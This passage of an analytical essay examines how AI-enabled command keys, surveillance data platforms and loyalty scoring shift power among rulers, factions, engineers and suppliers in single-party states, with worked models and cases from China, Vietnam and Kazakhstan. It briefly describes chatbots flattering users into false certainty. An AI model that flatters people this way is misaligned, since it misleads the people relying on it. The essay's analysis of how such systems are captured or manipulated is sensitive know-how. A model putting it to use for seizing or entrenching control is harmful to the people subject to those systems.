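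Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* also suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, and geofencing, which confines a machine to a set area. With both limits, a provincial police chief's key would be of little use against the politburo. The limits would do less to restrain the commander of the capital's police, whose ordinary duties cover the streets around the politburo's offices.

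Unlike nuclear weapons, which are safe while locked, automated guards leave the ruler unprotected if they stay locked. Plotters who have some human troops might only need to stop the machines, so an assessor must count the people who could block an order as well as those who could give one.

### The arithmetic of shared keys

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a key among *n* people so that any *m* of them can use it, while fewer than *m* learn nothing about it. If *m* is two, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person holds one other point on the line. A line through a single point could cross the axis at any height, so one holder learns nothing about the key, but any two holders can draw the line and find it. If *m* is three, the line is replaced by a curve that takes three points to determine, and higher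 values of *m* follow the same pattern. In Shamir's example of company cheques, a device combines the pieces, signs the cheque and then destroys the key, so it stores no secret between uses.

Capturing the force requires *m* of the *n* holders. Blocking every order requires *n* − *m* + 1, because fewer than *m* holders then remain outside the group. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so each extra holder needed to capture the force reduces the number needed to block it by one. The table assumes, for illustration, that each holder has an independent 10 per cent chance of joining a plot.

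| Rule | Holders needed to seize control | Holders needed to block | Chance that enough join to seize | Chance that enough join to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

With 3 of 5, it takes three people to seize control and three to block an order, and both are much less likely than with a single key. With 5 of 5, one refusal or death paralyses the force. With 2 of 5, two rival pairs could give opposite valid orders, a risk the percentages don't show. To prevent this, *m* must be more than half of *n*. Adding holders can make both seizing and blocking harder. A 4 of 7 rule requires four people for either, but four people also have to be found in an emergency.

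A purge also changes the numbers. If the ruler arrests two of five holders and doesn't replace them, a 3 of 5 rule becomes 3 of 3, and any remaining holder can block an order. If he does replace them, whoever advises him on appointments may gradually gain control of a majority of the holders. The percentages are too optimistic if several holders owe their careers to the same patron, because they will tend to join a plot together.

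Requiring consent from separate groups would help prevent any one group from seizing control of automated forces. Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, gives the example of a treaty under which two Russians and two Americans must agree before an action can go ahead. A party could similarly require two of three generals and two of three politburo members, so that no plot confined to the army could command the machines. But any two of the generals could block an order, whereas under an ordinary 4 of 6 rule it would take three people.

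Holders can also have unequal shares. Shamir describes a company whose president has enough pieces to sign alone, while other executives must combine theirs. A ruler who rejected equality with his colleagues might accept having more shares than each of them, but too few to act alone. Suppose there are seven shares, two for him and one for each of five colleagues, and an order needs four. He can act with any two colleagues, and any four colleagues can act without him. If he dies, any four can still give orders, but any two can then block them.

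### Illness, death, isolation and removal

The table compares a personal key with keys that belong to offices and with a 3-of-5 rule in which the ruler is one of the five.

| Event | Ruler's personal key | Keys held by offices | Shared key, 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | Nobody can give orders, or aides give them in his name | A deputy takes over once someone certifies the illness | Three of the other four can act |
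| Death | The force has no commander until someone replaces the key | The successor takes over once someone registers him | Three of the other four can act |
| Isolation | His captors can cut his link or force him to use his key | A deputy may take over by declaring him unreachable | Three of the other four can act, for him or against him |
| Disputed removal | The machines still obey him | The machines obey whoever the updated list names | Any three holders can decide, whatever the party voted |

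A planned medical absence is the easiest to handle, because the ruler can transfer command in advance. Yeltsin handed control of the nuclear briefcase to his prime minister for heart surgery in 1996, and Tsypkin recounts that he took it back as soon as he woke from the anaesthetic. A stroke would leave no time for such a handover, so a doctor or a party official would have to declare the ruler unfit, which would in effect give that person some control over who commands the forces.

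Isolation is harder to handle because the machines can't distinguish a captive ruler from one who is asleep or out of range. If they stand down when his link fails, anyone who runs the link can remove his protection by cutting it. If control passes to a deputy, the deputy has a reason to cut the link. If the machines keep following their last orders, they would protect the ruler for a while but might also keep out his rescuers. The least bad arrangement is probably for them to follow their last orders for a short, fixed time and then accept orders only from a majority of a group of officials. The ruler would have to trust that majority more than he trusts any one deputy.

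### Person, office or party body

A machine identifies an office by a key and a list that links the key to that office, so a rule that machines accept orders from the general secretary means in practice that they accept orders from whoever the list names. Assigning keys to offices therefore gives the party real control only if its leading bodies also control changes to the list. If the ruler's private staff can edit the list, the ruler personally controls the office's key.

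Paul Bracken, a scholar of nuclear command whom Wellerstein cites, argues that nuclear weapons under civilian control belong to the state, not to the leader or even his office. A ruling party could apply the same principle by giving its central committee final authority. Someone would then have to certify that the committee had met properly and how it had voted. An official loyal to the ruler could refuse to certify a vote against him, while one loyal to the security chief could certify a vote that never took place.

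The party could remove this official by having each member sign his vote with his own key and letting the machines count the signatures. But the signatures would also be valid if the security service had locked the members in the building and forced them to vote. Human officers may notice such coercion and hold back. During South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, several commanders refused orders, which, according to Forethought, probably prevented something worse. Delaying the change of leader after a vote would give members time to report that they had voted under threat, but it would also give the ruler time to arrest those who had voted against him.

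The arrangement hardest to capture would probably let office-holders give daily orders but require a large majority of a party body to approve any change to the list of people who can give orders, the software or the power to disable the machines. The ruler could still command the machines but could not make himself irremovable, so a ruler strong enough to choose the arrangement would reject this one. In a highly personalised regime, an assessor should assume that the machines obey the ruler personally unless there is evidence otherwise, and then ask who runs his link to them and who could replace his key if he died.

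### Public evidence from China

China's published position is that humans stay in command. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched roughly 57,000 articles from the army's official newspaper. The number stating that a human commander keeps the final decision over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that increase reflects the growth in articles mentioning AI, from 967 to 2,513. The stated reason is that only a human can bear responsibility for war. This position rules out a machine as commander but leaves open whom the machines should obey if the party and its leader disagree.

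China's formal arrangements favour the leader. Under the Chairman Responsibility System, Xi Jinping has authority over the armed forces as chairman of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands them. The commission has had seven seats since 2017, but Lim reports that purges had left only Xi and one other member by August 2026. China has not announced any rule requiring commission members to consent to orders for an automated force, but purges could quickly make such a rule unworkable. If orders needed the consent of four of the seven members, nobody could now command the force. If they needed a majority of the sitting members, both men would have to agree. Lim thinks Xi may see the commission as increasingly ceremonial, which could make him willing to leave the seats empty.

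Less is public about the machines themselves. Many Western states publish detailed procedures for reviewing new weapons, but China does not, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III*. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* finds that outsiders lack the reliable access needed to measure how far the army has integrated AI, and it places AI-enabled command in the distant future.

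The army's relationship with the party may matter as much as the technology. Saunders (2026), in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, notes that many analysts assume a tacit bargain in which the party leaves the army some autonomy. If that autonomy included updating automated units, Xi could have sole authority to give orders while army officers kept the power to decide whose orders the machines accept. Lim's newspaper articles can't show whether this is the case because they describe a doctrine of command, not who controls access to the machines.

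## Engineers, suppliers and agencies that run the systems

The people who install, repair and update the machines that guard a ruler may be able to change whose orders the machines accept. The threat to rulers from their own protectors used to come mainly from armed men with access to the palace. Automation extends it to database administrators, software engineers and the companies that employ them, groups that have seldom mattered in elite politics.

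### The guardianship dilemma

In its simple form, the guardianship dilemma is that guards strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to replace him. This implies that a ruler is in most danger from his guards when he faces a serious outside threat, because that is when he strengthens them. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that this is wrong, because guards who seize power must then face the threat themselves. For example, a general who overthrows the ruler during a rebellion still has to defeat the rebels.

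In their model, a ruler decides how many resources to give a general, who then decides whether to attempt a coup. Whoever is in charge afterwards faces the outside threat, which may be a foreign army or a domestic uprising. The general's strength, *S*, is his resources multiplied by his competence, on a scale where the ruler's own defences count as 1. A coup succeeds with probability *S*/(*S* + 1), and the general defeats a threat of size *T* with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). His payoff is 1 for ruling the country and *b* for serving a ruler who survives, and attempting a coup reduces his payoff by *c*.

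Loyalty is therefore worth *b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*) to the general. A coup is worth *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) − *c*, because he must defeat both the ruler and the threat. He stays loyal if *T* is at least (*S*/*c*) × [*S*/(*S* + 1) − *b* − *c*]. The table uses the values McMahon and Slantchev chose for their charts (*b* = 0.25, *c* = 0.3, and threats of 1 and 4) and adds two strengths for illustration.

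| General's strength | Outside threat | Chance he defeats the threat | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 0.08 | below 0 |

The stronger general attempts a coup when the threat is small but stays loyal when it is large. A ruler who knows that the threat is small can cut the general's strength to 2, which keeps him loyal but weakens the country's defenses. McMahon and Slantchev prove that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup in this way. A coup becomes possible again when only the general knows how large the threat is. If the ruler expects a threat of 4 and strengthens the general to match, the general will attempt a coup if the threat is really 1. If the ruler instead keeps the general's strength at 2 and the threat turns out to be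 4, the general has only a one-in-three chance of defeating it.

A security service that runs an AI monitoring system both guards the ruler and is his main source of information about threats. The gap between what it knows and what he knows is probably wider than with an ordinary army. In the model, narrowing that gap would make the ruler safer, so a second source of information may help him more than additional troops.

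McMahon and Slantchev stress that their model is not a general model of coups, because it leaves out how plotters organise. They also suggest that a very large and complex army may be too hard for any general to coordinate, which could help explain why the Soviet, North Korean and Chinese armies stayed out of politics. They think such armies would be exceptional, but these are the armies that large single-party states have. Automation would weaken this protection if one command could move machines that had replaced dozens of separate units.

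Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can also be disloyal without staging a coup, by refusing to put down an uprising. He argues that rulers fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the old ruler. This applies even more to technical staff, since any new government will want people who can keep the databases running. A ruler should therefore worry at least as much about engineers who let a system fail when he needs it as about engineers who want his job.

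### The coercive dilemma

A ruler also has to decide how many security services to have. Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that autocrats face a coercive dilemma, because the best organisation for preventing coups is a poor one for controlling the population. To prevent coups, a ruler wants a fragmented and socially exclusive apparatus, with several competing services that recruit from groups he trusts. To control unrest, he wants a unitary and inclusive one, with a single coordinated service and informers in every part of society. He therefore builds for whichever threat seems worse when he takes power.

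Saddam Hussein's Iraq had several intelligence agencies and armed forces with no authority to coordinate them, whereas East Germany had one powerful secret police, the Stasi. A regime can switch between these structures. Greitens, for example, classifies Chile's services as fragmented until 1977 and unitary afterwards.

In her account, fragmentation has two drawbacks. Rival services that recruit narrowly collect and analyse intelligence badly, so they can't identify individual opponents before a protest starts. Their officers also have professional and social reasons to escalate violence.

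AI seems to offer a partial way out of the dilemma, because software could search all the services' records together while their officers, weapons and commanders stayed separate. That would make it less of a problem that the services don't share information, but rival officers would still try to look tougher than each other. It would also create a new post, because someone would have to run the shared database, and that person would know more than any of the service chiefs.

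### Distributed surveillance in China

China already spreads surveillance work widely without AI, dividing it among several security agencies and giving many of the tasks to civilians. In an interview with Parete, *China's Sentinel State* (2024), Minxin Pei calls this distributed surveillance. He says a central agency like the Stasi requires a large bureaucracy that "could ultimately threaten the ruling party itself".

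Pei (2024), in *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy*, used local yearbooks, police gazetteers and policing textbooks to work out who does what. The political security units of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, do most of the domestic political spying. The Ministry of State Security has a smaller domestic role and concentrates on ethnic minorities and people with suspected foreign connections. Pei estimates that the political security units have 60,000 to 100,000 officers, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. The Stasi had one full-time employee for every 165 people. (International comparisons of this kind are rough. Pei gives a figure of one KGB officer per 595 people in the Soviet Union, while Greitens gives one internal security officer per 5,830.)

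These officers are too few to follow many people themselves, so they investigate the most important cases and supervise ordinary police stations, which do the routine watching. Civilians supply much of the information. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that there are 9.8 to 15.4 million general informants, not counting the specialised ones the police recruit. Neighbourhood committees, universities and state-owned companies also take part.

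The party coordinates all this through political-legal committees at every level of the state, which Pei says no Soviet-bloc regime had. It also has a say in appointments. In the city of Xinyang, for example, the local party committee and the higher-level state security agency jointly choose the heads of the local state security bureau. China therefore seems to have escaped part of Greitens's dilemma. Its services are divided, as coup-proofing requires, but a party body coordinates them and the informers reach deep into society.

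The arrangement can slow the response to protests. Pei told Cheung in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (2024) that the protests against covid lockdowns in 2022 surprised the leadership partly because they began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. Officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing, and an earlier crackdown might have prevented copycat protests. An automated system could have reacted sooner, but only if someone had authorised it to act without waiting for those instructions.

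Most of Pei's evidence concerns ordinary people, such as members of banned religious groups, repeat petitioners and former soldiers. Little of it covers who watches the politburo, although Pei thinks that only regime insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi Jinping. His account of distributed surveillance is therefore better evidence of how a party keeps its secret police weak than of how it finds plots at the top.

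### One data platform or several

Dividing surveillance among several agencies protects the party partly because no agency sees everything the others collect. A shared data platform would undermine that protection if it let one agency see all the data, even with the agencies still formally separate. The party would still appoint the platform's director, but a committee that can judge a police chief by his arrests may not know how the director uses his access.

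China has long wanted integrated data. The Ministry of Public Security has spent two decades building an intelligence system to help police analysis reach decision-makers, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Behind Golden Shield China Reforms Public Security Intelligence*. Human Rights Watch's *China Police Big Data Systems Violate Privacy, Target Dissent* (2017) describes police platforms that could flag unusual behaviour, such as a person with a home in the city often staying at a local hotel. Such platforms can also flag a deputy minister's unusual behaviour, provided that someone authorises their use on senior officials.

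Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, reports that under the latest plan, from June 2026, China's National Data Administration wants datasets for training AI in 19 sectors, including public security. The system would be "physically distributed but logically centralized", meaning that agencies would keep data in different places, while a national platform, which began a trial in April 2026, would catalogue it and let users search for it. Hoffman notes that a 2015 plan used the same phrase and that progress has been uneven.

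This falls well short of a single database on the elite. The plan mainly concerns training data, and the body in charge of it is not a security service. Because the data is stored in separate places, each agency may also be able to disconnect its own servers, which would limit the centre's power. But agencies may not have equal access. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, the state-supervised marketplaces where organisations trade data must give that data to the police and state security services on demand. If only the security services can demand everyone else's records, integration strengthens them against the rest of the party.

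Vietnam has put the police in charge of the platform itself. Its Ministry of Public Security launched a national data centre in February 2025 to integrate, store, share and analyse state agencies' data, as Khai Tung and Hai Yen reported in *Vietnam launches national data center for digital society, economy development* (2025). A major general runs the centre, according to the ministry's *National Data Center guides the enforcement of Data Law* (2025). By December 2025 the centre had integrated data from 16 national databases, VietNamNet reported in *General Secretary To Lam data is a new asset powering national progress*, an article on a visit by the party leader that month.

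To Lam headed the ministry until 2024, so he knows its senior officers and may have good reason to trust them. A successor from another part of the party would have to rely on a platform run by people he had not chosen. The ministry plans two more centres, according to Vietstock's *Vietnam inaugurates National Data Centre* (2025). These could protect the data against a fire or a power cut, but not against a disloyal minister, because he would control all three. None of these reports shows that the ministry uses the centre to monitor the party leadership.

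To compare the possible arrangements using invented numbers, suppose a platform with all the data has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a plot, one with half the data has a 40 per cent chance, and separate platforms detect plots independently. An operator who joins a plot can hide it on his own platform but not on the other.

| Arrangement | Ordinary plot detected | Plot that includes one operator detected |
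|---|---|---|
| One platform with all the data | 80% | 0% |
| Two platforms, each with half the data | 64% | 40% |
| Two platforms, each with all the data | 96% | 80% |

The first two rows reproduce the coercive dilemma, because integration is better against ordinary plotters but division is better against the people who run the system. The third row seems to solve it, but two rival agencies would know everything about the elite, and either could use that for blackmail. A second agency, like Sagan's extra guards, also adds people who might turn disloyal. The 96 per cent figure is also too high if both platforms use the same software, since they would tend to miss the same plots.

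AI therefore eases but does not remove the trade-off for a ruler who can afford two complete systems and keep them separate. A cheaper safeguard is to have one agency run the platform and another record every search and every deleted alert. The second agency would need staff who understand the records and report to someone other than the platform's director.

### How engineers differ from palace guards

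Like palace guards, engineers have access that most of the elite lack. They may know things nobody else in the regime does, such as why two databases don't match or which update will disable a camera network. But they usually have no troops, are unknown to the public and don't share a commander. A guard regiment lives in one barracks and can move on one man's order, while the engineers behind a surveillance platform may work for three companies and two ministries, and each may understand only part of it.

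These differences matter because plotters have to convince others that they will win, and an unknown database administrator would probably convince nobody. Even if he locked every minister out of the system, he would still need someone the army and the party would obey.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a person with a strength of 0.5 would succeed in a coup only one time in three, and would stay loyal however small the outside threat. But the same person could be dangerous as a partner. Suppose the ruler has kept a general loyal by cutting his strength to 2, and the outside threat is 1. If an engineer switches off half of the ruler's defences for the general, his chance of success rises from 67 to 80 per cent. A coup is then worth 0.23 to him and loyalty still only 0.17, so he now has a reason to attack.

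A faction may coerce engineers into helping it. A security minister who wants the system to work for him can threaten to arrest them, and they have no armed colleagues to protect them. Even engineers loyal to the ruler may give in, so their loyalty is a poor guide to what they will do. Scarce knowledge gives them some protection, because a faction that imprisons the only person who understands a system may be unable to use it. For the same reason, the ruler can't purge his engineers as freely as his generals.

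In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler does better to hire the most competent general he can find and limit his resources, although some scholars think that dictators prefer incompetent officers because they are more loyal. The equivalent for technical staff is to hire good engineers, pay them well enough to value the regime and give each of them narrow access. Narrow access slows repairs, and in an emergency the ruler will be under pressure to give one trusted engineer access to every system.

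Engineers would be more like guards if machines replaced most soldiers, because an engineer who could alter the list of people entitled to give orders would in effect control troops. He would still lack public standing, but he might need it less if nobody could resist him. At today's level of automation, an assessor should treat engineers mainly as people whom a general, a minister or the head of the ruler's guard might recruit or coerce, and should ask which of those officials already supervises them.

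### Suppliers and the access they keep

Suppliers need continuing access to surveillance systems to maintain them. Pei told China Leadership Monitor that face-recognition cameras need constant cleaning, integrated data networks are prone to faults, and the systems need regular updates. Local governments pay about 85 per cent of China's domestic security costs, and many are short of money. A regime that falls behind on maintenance may not learn which parts have stopped working until a crisis.

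Foreign suppliers can keep remote access to the systems they sell. Geedge, a Chinese company that sells censorship systems abroad, is the best-documented recent case because its internal files leaked. A researcher at InterSecLab found that Geedge's employees in China manage the systems remotely and that students at a Chinese state laboratory receive data on internet users in client countries, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Kazakhstan was the company's first foreign government client.

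Remote management means that Geedge's clients rely on people they can't arrest, though it doesn't prove that Geedge has ever interfered in a client's politics. If a ruler wanted to cut off plotters' communications during a coup, the people able to do it, or to prevent it, might be in another country. A foreign supplier has even less chance of ruling than a local engineer, but its staff are harder to take hostage and it has its own government's backing. That government will usually prefer the ruler it already deals with, though it might prefer a rival who offered it more.

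Vietnam's leaders evidently want to avoid this sort of dependence. In August 2026, the Ministry of Public Security reported that the National Data Center had been asked to master core technologies (*National Data Center requested to master core technologies*, 2026). The Vietnamese company FPT had presented its products at the centre's opening a year earlier under a slogan that included the words "Technological Sovereignty", according to FPT's *Ministry of Public Security launches National Data Center No. 1* (2025). Using a domestic supplier removes the risk from foreign staff, but any local faction that can pressure the company could then gain access to the system.

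China relies heavily on domestic companies too. Pei told Parete that Alibaba and Tencent worked with the state on health-tracking systems during the pandemic. Government agencies share work on the Great Firewall with outside organisations, which win contracts and tenders, according to GFW Report's *Geedge & MESA Leak*. CSET's *How China harnesses data fusion to make sense of surveillance data* describes a surveillance project in Fujian province that used products from several AI companies.

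Having several suppliers doesn't always make a ruler less dependent on each. If one company provides the cameras, another the face-recognition software and a third the database, any of them may be able to stop the whole system. If each independently has a 5 per cent chance of failing or refusing to cooperate in a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 14 per cent. On the same assumptions, with two duplicate suppliers, either of which could run the whole system alone, the chance of losing both is 0.25 per cent. But duplicates cost more and give a second company access to the same secrets. An assessor should therefore find out whether suppliers do the same job or different parts of one job.

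The party can also place its own members among the technical staff. Pei describes party cells throughout Chinese society, including in factories. Vietnam's national data centre got its party organisation on the day the centre was founded, according to the Ministry of Public Security's *National Data Center Party Organization holds first Party Congress for 2025–2030 term* (2025). Such cells probably have the strengths and weaknesses that Matthews found in political officers. Their members can hear that an engineer is unhappy or has started meeting a general's aide, but a party secretary who can't read code will not notice a hidden change to the software.

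A deputy minister of public security oversaw the congress of the data centre's party organisation, so the cell's reports may go to the same ministry that runs the centre. If so, they would help the minister control his engineers without helping the politburo control him.

Police inspections of companies raise the same difficulty. China's Ministry of Public Security has drafted rules that would broaden police supervision of how companies handle cybersecurity and data, according to MLex's *China plans expanded police oversight covering data security, personal-data protection* (2025). If an inspection uncovered a supplier's hidden access to a government system, the police would know before anyone else in the party and could close the access, report it or keep it for themselves.

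## How a faction could distort what the ruler is told about loyalty

A faction that cannot give orders to the machines may still influence the ruler who does. He decides whom to promote, transfer and arrest, but he relies on other people to tell him who is loyal. If they mislead him, he may use his security forces against loyal officials.

### Why a feared ruler learns little

Rulers had this problem long before AI because, as Wintrobe pointed out, repression hides discontent from them. Suppose 20 of a ruler's 100 most senior officials secretly oppose him. If 15 of the 20 dare to criticise him, the 85 who praise him include only five opponents, so praise is a fairly good sign of loyalty. If fear makes all 100 praise him, he can no longer use praise to tell the 20 opponents from the other 80 officials.

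Evidence from Kazakhstan suggests that surveillance silences well-informed people most. Karpa's *Surveillance Silences the Informed* describes a survey experiment with 5,025 people there in November 2023. Those who first read a reminder that the government can access their online activity were 3.3 percentage points more likely than a control group to choose "prefer not to answer" on questions about protest, Western sanctions on Russia and the invasion of Ukraine. The reminder had no effect on a question about working hours, so it did not simply make people wary of surveys. Nearly all of the effect came from people who followed foreign media, who were normally more willing to answer than everyone else. The increase was 6.1 points among them and a statistically insignificant 0.9 points among the rest. Telling a third group that encryption protected their answers did not make them more willing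 to answer.

Karpa surveyed citizens, not officials, and higher education made no significant difference, so "informed" here refers to access to foreign news rather than seniority. But a minister also knows a great deal that contradicts the official account and has more to lose by mentioning it, so he probably doesn't speak more freely than an informed citizen in Almaty.

AI doesn't easily overcome people's reluctance to speak openly, because it learns from what they were willing to say. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) summarises a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang, who used 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and a Chinese company's own model for scoring political sensitivity. Training on more censored posts hardly improved the results, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved them significantly,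 since people there wrote things that Weibo users avoided. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) points out that data from democracies can therefore help AI used for repression. Carnegie Endowment (2026) applies the same argument to the AI tools that now censor WeChat, Weibo and Douyin. In an interview with Truex, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Margaret Roberts explains that the weakness may matter most in a crisis, because people suddenly write what they had been avoiding and the model has few examples of it.

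A ruler has no equivalent of uncensored Twitter for learning what his generals and politburo members think. He can use records of their movements and payments, which are harder to fake than praise, but he needs someone to interpret them.

### Competent advisers and loyal ones

The person best able to interpret such records may also be the most dangerous to employ. "Dictators and Their Viziers", by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, presents what Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. A competent adviser can judge which plots would succeed, so he knows when betraying the ruler would benefit him. Vulnerable rulers therefore tend to prefer mediocre advisers.

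An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose one plot in four would succeed if the adviser kept quiet about it. He gains 5 units by keeping quiet about a plot that succeeds and loses 5 by keeping quiet about one that fails. If he can't tell which plots would succeed, keeping quiet loses him an average of 2.5 units per plot, so he reports them all. If he can tell, he reports the three that would fail and joins the fourth. Until then, the ruler has received only accurate warnings from him.

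A monitoring system could give a mediocre adviser the knowledge he lacked. In the illustration, his loyalty depends entirely on his ignorance, and a ruler who puts him in charge of the system removes that ignorance. For generals, McMahon and Slantchev suggest hiring a competent one and limiting his resources, but the ruler can't easily do the same with an adviser. An adviser's strength is what he knows, so limiting him means withholding information, which makes his advice worse.

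One of the paper's authors calls it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning it gives a rough idea of how things work but is no use for precise forecasts. Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on an extension in which the ruler's right-hand man can try to take his place through a palace or military coup. In another model, from *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose later. He therefore cares more about loyalty and less about competence, and makes worse decisions. This can leave a rational ruler in an information bubble even in a highly institutionalised regime, so a party with working committees is not immune.

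### From records to the ruler's briefing

A loyalty assessment goes through several stages before it reaches the ruler, and the people at each stage have some discretion. The table lists who they might be in a typical single-party state.

| Stage | Who controls it | What they could change | Who might benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Agencies and companies that hold the records | Omit an official's records or add an unreliable informer's report | The agency's own leaders and their allies |
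| Labels | Investigators who decide which past cases count as disloyalty | Treat members of a defeated faction as traitors | The faction that defeated them |
| Scoring | Engineers, and officials who approve the settings | Give more weight to behaviour common among a rival's followers | The head of monitoring or his patron |
| Summary | Analysts, or software they instruct | Leave out doubts and innocent explanations | The analysts' superiors |
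| Briefing | The security chief or the ruler's private office | Choose which cases the ruler sees, and when | Whoever controls access to the ruler |

The system learns what disloyalty looks like from officials whom the regime has already labeled disloyal. These labels deserve particular attention because they look like a technical matter. If an earlier purge removed generals from one province because their patron had lost a power struggle, the system may learn to treat ties to that province as a warning sign, even if no engineer falsifies anything. The winners of that struggle then have an advantage in the next one, and the ruler sees a score, with no sign that it reflects the earlier struggle.

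Officials who belong to no conspiracy also distort information. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and inflate signs of danger when leaders demand vigilance. Companies also have reason to overstate the reliability of the systems they sell. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that automation can make bad information look like authoritative data. A ruler who would question a rumour from an informer may accept the same rumour once it is part of a score of, say, 87 out of 100.

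Changes late in the process are easier to make but also easier to discover. A private secretary needs no technical skill to leave a page out of the morning folder, but the original assessment still exists and someone else could show it to the ruler. If the agency that holds the travel records omitted a journey at the start, everyone who handled the data afterwards could be honest and the briefing would still be wrong. The ruler could not tell from a low score whether the official was blameless or his records were missing.

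### Hiding, framing and flattering

A faction can hide a plotter by keeping evidence about him from the ruler, or make a loyal rival look disloyal. It can also flatter the ruler by telling him what he wants to hear about his popularity or judgement.

Hiding disloyalty helps a faction only if it has a plot to protect, and the disloyalty must stay hidden until the plot succeeds. Any official who wants to keep his job has a reason to flatter the ruler, whether or not he belongs to a faction. AI may also flatter the ruler. Marcus, in *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, comments on a Princeton study of chatbots that agree too readily with their users, and quotes its warning that they can produce "belief markedly divergent from reality". The study does not deal with rulers, but a ruler who asks such a chatbot whether his defence minister is plotting,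 and receives a fluent case for his own suspicion, may become more confident without learning anything.

Framing opponents may be the most useful method for a faction because the ruler removes them himself. He can lawfully order the arrests, so the faction needs neither troops nor control of the command keys. The victims' friends will probably blame the ruler. The faction gains even if it never attempts a coup. For example, a faction with nine of the 25 seats on a politburo is four short of a majority. It would have a majority if the ruler dismissed four opponents and took its advice on their replacements, or if he dismissed eight and left the seats empty.

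The system's unintended errors make it easier for a faction to frame officials. In the earlier example of 3,000 monitored officials, each of the 35 or so whom the system flagged had roughly a 15 per cent chance of being a plotter. Suppose that leaving a plotter in place does the ruler 20 times as much harm as removing any official, loyal or not. He should then remove anyone with more than a 5 per cent chance of plotting, so he should remove everyone on the list unless investigators he trusts can clear them. A faction could add about 70 innocent officials to the list before the average chance fell below 5 per cent. The ruler might know that most people on the list were loyal and still think it prudent to dismiss them all.

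Successfully framing one official can also make it easier to frame the next. Once the ruler has dismissed a general as a traitor, the system can learn from the general's file as an example of disloyalty, and his friends and former staff start to resemble a known traitor's network. However, a framed official knows that he is innocent and may find a way to say so, whereas hiding a real plotter gives nobody a reason to complain. The ruler may also start to wonder who wrote the list of suspects if every name on it belongs to one camp.

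### The red health codes in Henan

The misuse of covid health codes in Henan gives some idea of how easily officials can manipulate an automated status system. In April 2022, four rural banks in the province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Customers began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to recover their money or protest. In June, many found their codes had turned red, which restricted their movements. The authorities were supposed to give red codes only to infected people, suspected cases and their close contacts.

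The city's discipline inspectors found that 1,317 customers had received red codes, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Of these, 446 received them after arriving in Henan and scanning codes at local venues, and the other 871 were not in the province. Feng Xianbin and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, decided to assign the codes. Feng headed a department of the city's epidemic control centre and was also a senior figure in the city's political-legal committee, the type of party body that coordinates China's security agencies. He and Zhang had two other officials and a deputy manager of a city data company carry out the decision.

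Feng lost his party and government posts, and Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion. As far as the announcement shows, the other three kept their jobs; one received a serious demerit and two received demerits. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* refers to five government officials, but China Daily and Caixin Global's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China’s Health Code System* (2022) count four officials and one company executive. A lawyer told Sixth Tone that these were internal party punishments and that any legal liability had yet to be settled.

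So five people were able to change the status of more than a thousand through staff who managed the system, without breaking into it. The change also affected people who had not gone near the banks. One depositor told Sixth Tone that the codes of four relatives registered at her address turned red with hers. The inquiry did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer details. After the punishments, Feng (2022) reported in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* on 8 July that some depositors had red codes again, and an official confirmed that the city had received complaints.

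The case is weaker evidence about deceiving a ruler. The officials used the codes to keep ordinary people away from a protest, and nobody has shown that they wanted to mislead their superiors about anyone's loyalty. The victims could also expose the scandal because they saw their own codes and knew they had followed the rules. They complained online and to journalists, and the codes of the depositor's family turned green on the day the story received heavy coverage. A general with a false loyalty score would not see it and could not take his complaint to the press, and he might notice only that someone else had been promoted instead of him.

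### One reader or many

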